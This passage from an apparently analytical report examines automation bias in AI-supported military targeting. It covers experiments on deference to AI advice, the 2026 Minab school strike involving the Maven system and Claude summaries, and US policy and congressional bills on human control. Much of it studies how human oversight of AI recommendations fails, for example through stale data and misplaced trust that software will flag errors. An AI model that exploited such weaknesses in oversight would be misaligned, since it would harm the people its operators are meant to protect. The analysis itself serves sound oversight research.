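Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the same question using a military task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right half the time, at random.

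People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was highest, at 25 per cent, among people with slightly more knowledge and experience, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. People also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which hid one of the aircraft's features completely. Those who had got every practice question right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

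Half the advice was correct, so switching was sometimes right. Among people who had done badly in practice, roughly half the switches by those with the least AI background corrected an error, compared with nearly 70 per cent by those with the most. Knowledge of AI therefore seems to help people judge when to follow advice, as well as making them follow it less often.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians,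 after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

This is encouraging, and military education may be part of the reason. But the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice questions right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, who did barely better than chance. Adjusting for practice scores accounts for some of this difference, but not for the three years between the two surveys, during which AI became far more familiar.

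Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people ignore good advice much more often than they follow bad advice. Their figures give reason to doubt this conclusion. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, the expected number of rounds with such advice is about 524. The analysis includes 516, so it must include many rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer seems to count as having rejected correct advice.

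The experiment also tested a simple confidence display. Cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when told that the adviser, human or AI, had "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. That would be sensible if the label were informative, but advisers labelled as well tested were wrong just as often as the others. An officer with the same habit could be misled by a label that was accurate for a desert campaign last year but doesn't hold for fighting in a city now.

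### When people overrule the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to real targeting. It describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of an AI targeting system. According to the abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprints, participants showed "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations to the display reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

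These results seem to conflict with the testimony of Israeli officers who approved names in Gaza within seconds. Both could be accurate, since participants in an experiment have no superior demanding more targets. Aversion to a machine's advice is also different from catching its mistakes. A reviewer who distrusts every recommendation equally will reject sound ones along with bad ones, and an explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice helps only if the advice is right. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

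Trainee officers in Australia almost entirely ignored labels like those from object-recognition software. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 of them video clips of about 20 seconds each. The trainees played a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. An approaching stranger carried a rifle or a camera in some clips, and a gun or a phone in others. Some clips included labels, and some of the labels were wrong.

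Neither correct nor wrong labels made a detectable difference to the trainees' decisions. A modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 81, but a large effect should have shown up.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation designed to leave them uncertain. They reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed with them at random.

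The most likely explanation for the difference is how well people could see for themselves. The Australian trainees watched a person and an object for up to 20 seconds and were confident in what they saw. Holbrook's participants were unsure, and people take advice when they are unsure. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also switched more in the harder rounds, which fits this pattern. But a good view isn't enough if people are too busy to use it. Skitka's students had perfectly accurate gauges and still followed most of the wrong instructions while working a joystick. An officer in Gaza who had never opened the intelligence behind a name was in a worse position to catch a mistake than either group.

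The effect of time pressure is harder to assess. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, time pressure did not make participants follow wrong advice more often, possibly because of how the experiment simulated it, but it did make them move further towards the wrong answer. AI advice also seems to have partly offset the general decline in performance under time pressure, so a hurried reviewer may need the software more and be worse at catching its errors.

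### From the laboratory to a headquarters

These error rates don't apply directly to combat. Half the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong, which no army would tolerate in a fielded system. The results are probably too optimistic as a result, because people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate, according to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. The participants also risked nothing, and in the easier half of the rounds they could check the aircraft against a guide. No such guide exists for deciding whether a man in a house is a fighter. Real stakes could make reviewers more careful, as the prospect of high collateral damage did in the Israeli experiments, or quicker to fire if they feel threatened. Comparisons between conditions, such as clear and unclear evidence, should carry over better than the rates.

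### A thousand recommendations a day

Even a good reviewer has limited time. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 5 per cent of them, or 50, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors lets 20 through, and one who catches 20 per cent lets 40 through. (All these rates are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic.)

One person reviewing all 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift without a break has 29 seconds for each. Spending five minutes on each would take 83 hours, or more than ten shifts. A headquarters with three reviewers could give that much time to 288 recommendations per shift, and would have to drop the other 712, postpone them or approve them with little checking.

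More accurate software would also reduce the number of errors that get through. If only 1 per cent of recommendations were wrong, the reviewer who catches 20 per cent of errors would miss eight a day, fewer than the better reviewer misses with the less accurate system. This is a fair argument for spending money on accuracy as well as on reviewers, though someone still has to establish that the error rate is 1 per cent.

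The approval rate cannot show which kind of reviewer the headquarters has:

| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Approval rate | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% of errors | 30 | 0 | 97% | 20 |
| Catches 20% of errors | 10 | 20 | 97% | 40 |
| Rejects 3% at random | 1 or 2 | 28 or 29 | 97% | 48 or 49 |

### Measuring whether review works

Supervisors can plant errors, as the experimenters did. If they mix 20 false recommendations into the day's thousand, the first reviewer should catch about 12 and the second about four, so one day's results would usually show the difference between them. The false cases must resemble the system's real mistakes, such as mistaking a man for his militant brother because he is carrying the brother's phone. Someone must also ensure that a planted target can never be sent to a weapon.

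Override records are useful if they include what the reviewer thought before seeing the software's answer. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of drone operators using intrusion-detection software, records decisions before and after the software's advice. The two rates that matter are how often people who were wrong accept a correct answer and how often people who were right resist a wrong one. A reviewer who always defers scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. In real operations, staff would also need later evidence of whether the reviewer or the software was correct, which they may never get once a building has been destroyed.

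CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that an officer in each unit document AI flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report mishaps. Written records matter because people don't reliably remember what they checked. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that professional pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. In the same study, pilots who felt personally accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, although the experimenters' attempt to impose accountability had no significant effect.

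Reviewers also need information that the software did not supply. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40 per cent of 50 errors. If they work from separate evidence and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16 per cent, so eight errors get through. If they read the same summary on the same screen, they may miss the same 20. Adding the second reviewer could then double the work of review and catch almost no additional errors.

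### The five-second proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and the rule would exclude defensive systems that must act without delay. ARI argues that people need about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding of a situation and gain little after seven. It calls five seconds a precondition for oversight and does not claim that the delay guarantees oversight.

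In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, one of the studies behind the number, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 drivers animated clips of motorway traffic lasting one to 20 seconds. The drivers then placed the surrounding cars on a plan and estimated their relative speeds. Their grasp of the layout stopped improving somewhere between seven and 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20. *Take over!*, a later paper by the same group (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020), puts the time that visually distracted drivers need at about seven seconds.

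This evidence supports a minimum longer than five seconds, even for knowing where things are. Deciding whether a vehicle is a lawful target is harder than placing it on a plan. The aircraft experiments allowed seven or ten seconds for a first judgment of a simple outline, and many civilian participants still did badly.

A minimum time also does little about the failures seen in wars and accidents. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the officer in Gaza who called himself a stamp of approval took 20 seconds. At five seconds each, one person could approve 5,760 targets in an eight-hour shift. The proposal concerns autonomous engagements, so it might not cover software that only recommends targets. Yet Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that people under time pressure find such recommendations hard to verify independently.

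The rule would still stop a force from counting a half-second veto as human control, and inspectors could check compliance from a weapon's logs. Commanders would also have to justify removing the human decision, whereas now they may have to justify keeping it. They would probably use the waiver most where jamming cuts the link to the operator, which ARI itself considers the strongest case for autonomy. Congress could make the rule more useful by also requiring forces to report how many planted errors their reviewers catch in the time they actually have.

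## Approving targets at speed in the 2026 Iran war

US officers reviewed targets for real strikes when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in what the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. They used the Maven Smart System to prepare strikes faster and in greater numbers than in earlier wars. On the first morning, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

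### How Maven prepares a strike

Project Maven began in 2017, when intelligence analysts often spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Its software searched the footage and alerted them to objects of interest. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that good image recognition was not enough, because analysts still had to work across eight disconnected screens. Engineers then joined the units that used the software, and Maven grew into a single program for planning strikes. By May 2026 it had more than 50,000 users.

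Suppose a strike cell, the headquarters group that prepares attacks, is looking for an Iranian missile launcher. Maven first combines data from different sources. In Iran, it merged radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The launcher might appear on a map with a drone image and an intercepted radio call attached.

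Maven can then nominate the launcher as a target and help staff rank it against others, but a person decides whether to pursue it. The software also identifies the friendly unit best placed to attack and proposes a munition and a direction of attack. Staff build the plan by clicking and dragging, as Albergotti describes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

A commander approves each target and must judge whether it is military or civilian. Hundreds of people can use the same display at once, which helps them agree quickly but also spreads any mistaken entry to all of them. After the strike, people still have to assess its effects from new images and reports.

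Maven also uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which, according to Albergotti, scan and summarise relevant documents. Claude might reduce 40 reports on a missile unit to one paragraph, and an officer who reads only that paragraph depends on what Claude included. Maven is a decision-support system, so it falls outside Directive 3000.09.

### What the Pentagon's figures measure

In his 14 May statement, Stanley gave three figures for Epic Fury, and each seems to describe a different part of the kill chain.

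| Stanley's figure | Step it probably measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Upwards of 13,000 targets" struck | Engage | How many strikes hit the wrong thing |
| Targeting timelines cut "from days into seconds" | Find and fix | Whether the time includes human approval |
| Synchronisation cut from weeks to hours | Target, for many strikes at once | How long anyone spent on a single target |

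The "seconds" cannot cover the whole chain, because a Tomahawk cruise missile flies at roughly 880 km an hour and takes about 34 minutes to reach a target 500 km away. Stanley did not explain where the measurement starts or ends. He was probably describing the search for targets, since he contrasted the new speed with Iraq and Afghanistan, where analysts sifted drone footage by hand. If he meant everything up to the order to fire, then the approval took seconds too.

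Synchronising strikes means arranging them so that aircraft and missiles arrive in the right order and stay out of each other's way. Doing this faster need not reduce the time anyone has to think about a target. The Air Force already needed only about 72 hours to plan a day of sorties, so the "weeks" given as the starting point must cover more than the daily air plan.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Maven helped staff cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. This fourth figure bears more directly on oversight because faster vetting, unlike a faster search, may shorten the human check itself.

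### Who reviewed the first day's targets

Over the 75 days up to Stanley's testimony, 13,000 targets works out to an average of about 173 a day. In the first 24 hours, according to Erfan, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also gives a figure of roughly 1,000 for that day, but for targets the software suggested. If both figures are exact and describe the same targets, officers struck nearly everything the software suggested. But planners had chosen many fixed targets long before the war, so it is more likely that the figures count different things, or that one changed its meaning as journalists repeated it. Claude's role is just as unclear. The Decoder credits it with suggesting targets, while Albergotti describes a tool for reading documents.

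Fixed military sites are "deliberate" targets, which planners select in advance. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, maintains a list of these targets compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers recheck the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel.

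Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started vetting.

CNN later reported, citing three sources, that senior officers had received warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). Staff added the targets to the strike list anyway, shortly before the war began. If this is right, the commanders knew they were approving targets based on old information, although perhaps not which entries were wrong.

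### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Erfan adds that a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

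An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, describes how such a note could get lost. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Congress's auditors reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the newspaper that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017.

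The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If that figure is exact, the imagery dated from about 2019, when the play area and painted walls were already visible from space. Newer images would have helped, but a careful look at the old ones might have been enough.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff who specialised in preventing civilian deaths. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dramatically scaled back the office Congress had created for this work, according to Michigan Public (2026). Erfan puts the cut across the department at roughly 90 per cent, which left fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site.

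A full team of ten could not have examined 1,000 targets closely on the day, but they could have started weeks earlier with the sites closest to homes, clinics and schools.

On the morning of 28 February, two Tomahawks hit the school during classes, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the building itself rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base next door, as Anzalone reports in *UN Report* (2026). The missiles seem to have gone where their operators sent them, so more accurate weapons would not have saved anyone.

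Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The Minab prosecutor's final count was 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

Iranian state media's figure of 168 has circulated in two forms. It is the total in the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), but Egypt Independent gives it as the number of children and adds 14 adults, which makes 182. The prosecutor's itemised count is probably closer to the truth. It also agrees with the UN mission, which attributed at least 178 deaths to two strikes, 22 of them at a sports complex in another city. (Central Command denies carrying out that second strike.)

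### An inquiry without a published report

President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. But *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) recalls that Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation and gave it to a general from outside Central Command. KEYT reports that, according to members of Congress, the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since.

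Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, told the House Armed Services Committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, according to *UN report* (Lotz, 2026). He also said the investigation was "coming to an end". An official later attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That is plausible, given the history of the file. But CNN also reported in July that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review, and quoted an official who accused Central Command of blocking others from looking into the strike.

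Senators have drafted a defence bill that would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he hands over details of the strike, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026).

The latest public news of the inquiry came on 15 October, when Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. According to Crust News' summary of that story, the inquiry blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. Officials described these findings from an unpublished report, so the weight given to each cause is unknown.

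In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it had not done "everything feasible" to verify that the school was a military objective, as the duty of precaution in the law of war requires. The mission described the failure as recklessness beyond negligence, which is different from finding that anyone knew children were inside. US officials did not respond to the mission's requests for information, and the State Department said the report was not credible.

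### Human error, software and time

In the first weeks, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from an ordinary human error, not new technology. Albergotti's sources agreed, and he argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake because an internet search could have found the school.

The history of similar errors supports them. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with the US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people in October 2015, before Project Maven existed. At Minab, too, people had left the entry uncorrected for about a decade before the war.

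Bloomberg's September investigation complicates this account. The order for a very large assault came in the last days of February, and staff had much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't do so for Minab. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

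If both accounts are right, the two safeguards depended on each other. Reviewers would ask software to compare images only if they already suspected a problem, and an outdated file gave them little reason to suspect one. Meanwhile, some of their colleagues assumed there was no problem when the software didn't flag one, the same mistake Skitka's students made with their automated aid.

Lack of time explains less than it seems to. Suppose a reviewer needs half an hour to compare satellite images of a building and search for its address online. A thousand targets would take 500 hours, which 32 people working eight-hour shifts could do in two days. Finding that many skilled people at short notice would be hard, but not impossible for a command about to start a war. Planners had also known about the compound for years, and they could have checked fixed targets like it long before anyone ordered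 an attack.

Extra time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to check something other than the entry itself, such as a current image, a map or the 2019 note. Tempo matters more for a target that appears suddenly, because nobody can check it in advance.

The public evidence indicates that people left a false entry uncorrected for years and that the final reviews missed it. There is also some evidence that haste and misplaced trust in Maven weakened those reviews. The evidence does not show that Maven or Claude picked out the school, so Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI for the strike overstates what is known.

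The error at Minab was in a database entry, and no public account suggests that Maven misread a picture of the school, so figures on Maven's image recognition do not settle the matter. The Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Such software has improved since then.

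### Whether a person's approval is enough

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over AI-supported decisions. The strike on a school in Minab illustrates their concern. Cooper insisted that humans had approved the strike, according to *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, published by the news aggregator Particle.news. If so, the school remained on the target list even though the procedure satisfied a human-in-the-loop rule.

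Defenders of the procedure can fairly reply that the approval failed because of bad information, and that better software is one way to improve it. An automatic comparison with public maps, which some targeting experts have proposed, might well have caught this error. Palantir's new function might well have caught it too, since it would search every entry for contradictions, including the many that no reviewer has reason to doubt.

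The new function could also make the old problem worse. Before the strike, staff who trusted Maven to find stale intelligence were relying on a function it did not have. Now that it has one, they have more reason to trust an entry it does not flag. But the function can only find contradictions in information it can reach, and the analyst's note from 2019 was in a system with no link to the target database. Unless someone connects those systems, an entry like Minab's could pass the new check, and the commander would approve it with more confidence than before.

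## The dispute over US rules in 2026

A few weeks before the Iran war began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every part of his department to become an "AI-first" warfighting force, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In his January AI strategy, Hegseth treats speed as decisive and ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of using imperfect systems. One of the strategy's main projects is to develop AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out the kill chain. The strategy left Directive 3000.09 in force, so weapons still had to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment".

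Hegseth also wanted AI companies to sign contracts that allow "any lawful use" of their products. No federal statute requires a person to approve each attack, and the directive is policy rather than law. A company that accepts the phrase is therefore relying on the law of war, and on rules the department can rewrite or waive, to limit how its products are used.

### A supplier's limits

Anthropic wanted firmer limits and asked for assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* traces the tension to the raid in which US forces, with help from AI, captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he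 accepted that the country might one day need them.

Pentagon officials answered that the law and the department's own policies set the limits, and that a supplier should have no say in military operations. They refused to give the assurances and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can bar a company from defence contracts.

In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court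 to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November. These cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, so they don't settle how much control an operator must have.

Both sides have a point, though about different risks. A general can't depend on software that a company might switch off or alter during a battle. But a company can refuse to vouch for its model in a particular role without keeping the ability to do either, and it knows better than most customers where the model fails. Anthropic's limit on weapons would probably have changed little in Iran, where people approved the targets.

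### The June memorandum

On 5 June President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. A yearly review suits the pace of the technology better than the usual ten-year limit, but unit training and checklists may not keep up.

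Trump required the updated directive to fit the memorandum's general policy, which favours quick adoption and calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The policy also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but may grant exceptions of up to a year.

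The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". The definition sets no time limit for the correction. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong truck at noon, staff notice the mistake on video that evening, and engineers fix the software before the next flight. The drone might count as controllable because staff monitored the outcome and engineers corrected the system, even though nobody could have stopped the attack.

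The accountability clause makes commanders responsible "at every level of command", but only for obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. CSIS nevertheless cites it in support of bringing targeting software under the directive. Commanders already answer for their attacks under the law of war and the existing directive, and the memorandum does not change that duty. Its only reference to human oversight of AI is a complaint that America's competitors show little regard for it.

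The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the coming update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. The national security memorandum would permit a rewrite on that scale but doesn't require one. An update that added a few definitions and kept the two rounds of senior review could also comply.

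### "Always in the loop"

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth over the summer asking what considerations were going into the revision. He told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions in the kill chain would make it easier to kill, and therefore easier to go to war. A defence official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator had "always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

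DoD Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, and its drafters left that phrase out on purpose. The directive lets officials approve weapons that select their own targets. Just Security also points out that the human-judgment standard does not require operators to be in constant control.

The official may have meant only that a person always chooses to activate the weapon and is accountable for the result. The directive is written on that assumption. But by this standard the Harpy, which picks its own target radar hours after launch, also has a human in the loop, so the phrase no longer distinguishes it from a missile whose operator chose the target.

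An officer who took this mistaken statement literally would conclude that Patriot's automatic mode breaks the rules, and a senator who did so might see no need to legislate.

### The September deadline

The deadline passed without a published update. In early December 2026 the public text was still the Department of Defense's January 2023 version, so nobody outside the government can say what a revision would change. Officials may have missed the date or finished a new version and withheld it. Trump's memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive matters, so part of the policy may stay secret in any case.

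The department must tell the defence committees about changes to the directive, so Congress may know more than the public. Everyone else can judge an operator or a weapon only by the 2023 requirements.

There is also evidence that written policy does not always reach the engineers. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report in which a congressional watchdog relayed officials' view that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines. The projects the watchdog surveyed included target-recognition systems. A better directive would have the same problem unless someone checked compliance.

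### What Congress proposed

Members of Congress tried to write their own limits, mostly through the annual defence policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June by 18 votes to 9, and the House passed one on 22 July. The committee released a negotiated text on 8 December (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), although Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers still disagreed on some points. The provisions below come from the June and July versions, and negotiators may since have altered or dropped them.

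| Proposal | Stage | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's framework | Part of the defence bill the committee approved in June | Human judgment, a way to intervene, and records of how the system chose targets |
| House extension of the directive | Part of the House committee's draft of the defence bill | Guidelines for planning and target-selection software |
| HALO Act | Separate bill, introduced in the Senate on 8 June | An accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements |
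| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Separate bill, introduced in the House in July | Human oversight or approval, and non-AI confirmation of targets |

The Senate committee's text would turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" from policy into law and add a requirement for "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". NOTUS objects that the text never details what this judgment would look like. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the framework elaborates on the principle by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would also have to give them adequate monitoring data.

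Both descriptions are fair. The committee specified the equipment an operator should have, but not how much the operator must know or how long they should think. An operator would gain a dependable way to stop a weapon, and after a bad strike investigators would have a record of the data and logic behind the choice of target. The committee also wants a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so a crew that stopped a mistaken shot could warn other crews about the fault.

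The duty to allow intervention would be hard to apply to a drone that loses its radio link in the last seconds of an attack. Lawyers could read the duty as lasting only until the link fails. Under a stricter reading, the drone would have to break off the attack, which would defeat the purpose of terminal guidance.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the provision would effectively override Trump's order by blocking the removal of humans from the kill chain. This overstates its effect, because the committee would write the existing review procedure into law, and officials can approve an autonomous weapon under that procedure. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its only outright ban in this area is on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

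### Rules for the officer at the screen

The House provision addresses the software that the directive leaves out. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would require guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The guidelines would cover operational planning, target development, the choice of munitions and recommendations to attack. They would apply to Maven, and probably also to a language model that condenses 40 intelligence reports into a paragraph.

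Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the provision a "big change". He argued that a conventional planning staff has built-in checks because many people with different expertise have to agree, whereas it is almost impossible to see how AI reached its answer. This slightly overstates the reliability of staff review, since several people reviewed the school building in Minab without correcting its entry. But a staff officer can at least explain an objection to colleagues.

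The effect on an officer approving targets would depend on what the department wrote. The guidelines could require the screen to show the date of the newest image, or require a second reviewer with separate evidence. They could also just repeat that personnel should exercise appropriate judgment.

The July bill, from House members Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs, is more specific. For its first five years, commanders would have to verify any AI-generated target with a source that isn't AI. If that took 15 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, it would occupy about 31 people for an eight-hour shift. The check would help in cases like that of B., the Israeli officer who approved names from Lavender in about 20 seconds each, because he would need other evidence that the man was a fighter.

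A requirement to confirm targets with a non-AI source might not have helped at Minab, because the outdated target database was a non-AI source. An officer could have used its incorrect record to confirm the school as a target. Requiring recent and independent evidence would be more useful than only excluding AI.

The bill's other main duty is looser than its title suggests. Axios quotes it as requiring "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of autonomous and AI-enabled weapons. Because of the "or", a person who watches several weapons and has a stop button might satisfy the requirement. The bill exempts missile defence, so Patriot crews could keep using automatic mode against missiles.

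### A named commander and a lost link

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act of 2026* contains the most detailed rules for operators. It would make a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed, and require that commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control".

A commander would find it hard to blame the software under such a rule. But the bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system. For a drone that a platoon flies, this could be a general hundreds of kilometres away. The general would know less about the target than the junior officer watching the video, and could realistically approve only a class of engagements in advance.

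Schiff would also restore the rule, dropped in 2023, that barred uncrewed weapons from picking new targets after losing their link to the operator. A Ukrainian-style drone could therefore finish its dive at a truck the pilot had marked, but could not search for another. The drawback is that an enemy could stop an autonomous search by jamming the link.

The bill would also give operators timely feedback on the "quality and sufficiency" of the data behind the system's output, which could include a warning that an image was seven years old. Its definition of an autonomous weapon would cover systems that can "identify, select, or engage" targets by themselves, while the directive's wording is "select and engage". A fire-and-forget missile engages its target without further help, so it might count as autonomous under the bill even though a person chose the target. The same missile would also seem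 to fit the bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, and lawyers would have to work out which definition applied.

### Rival ways to rewrite the rules

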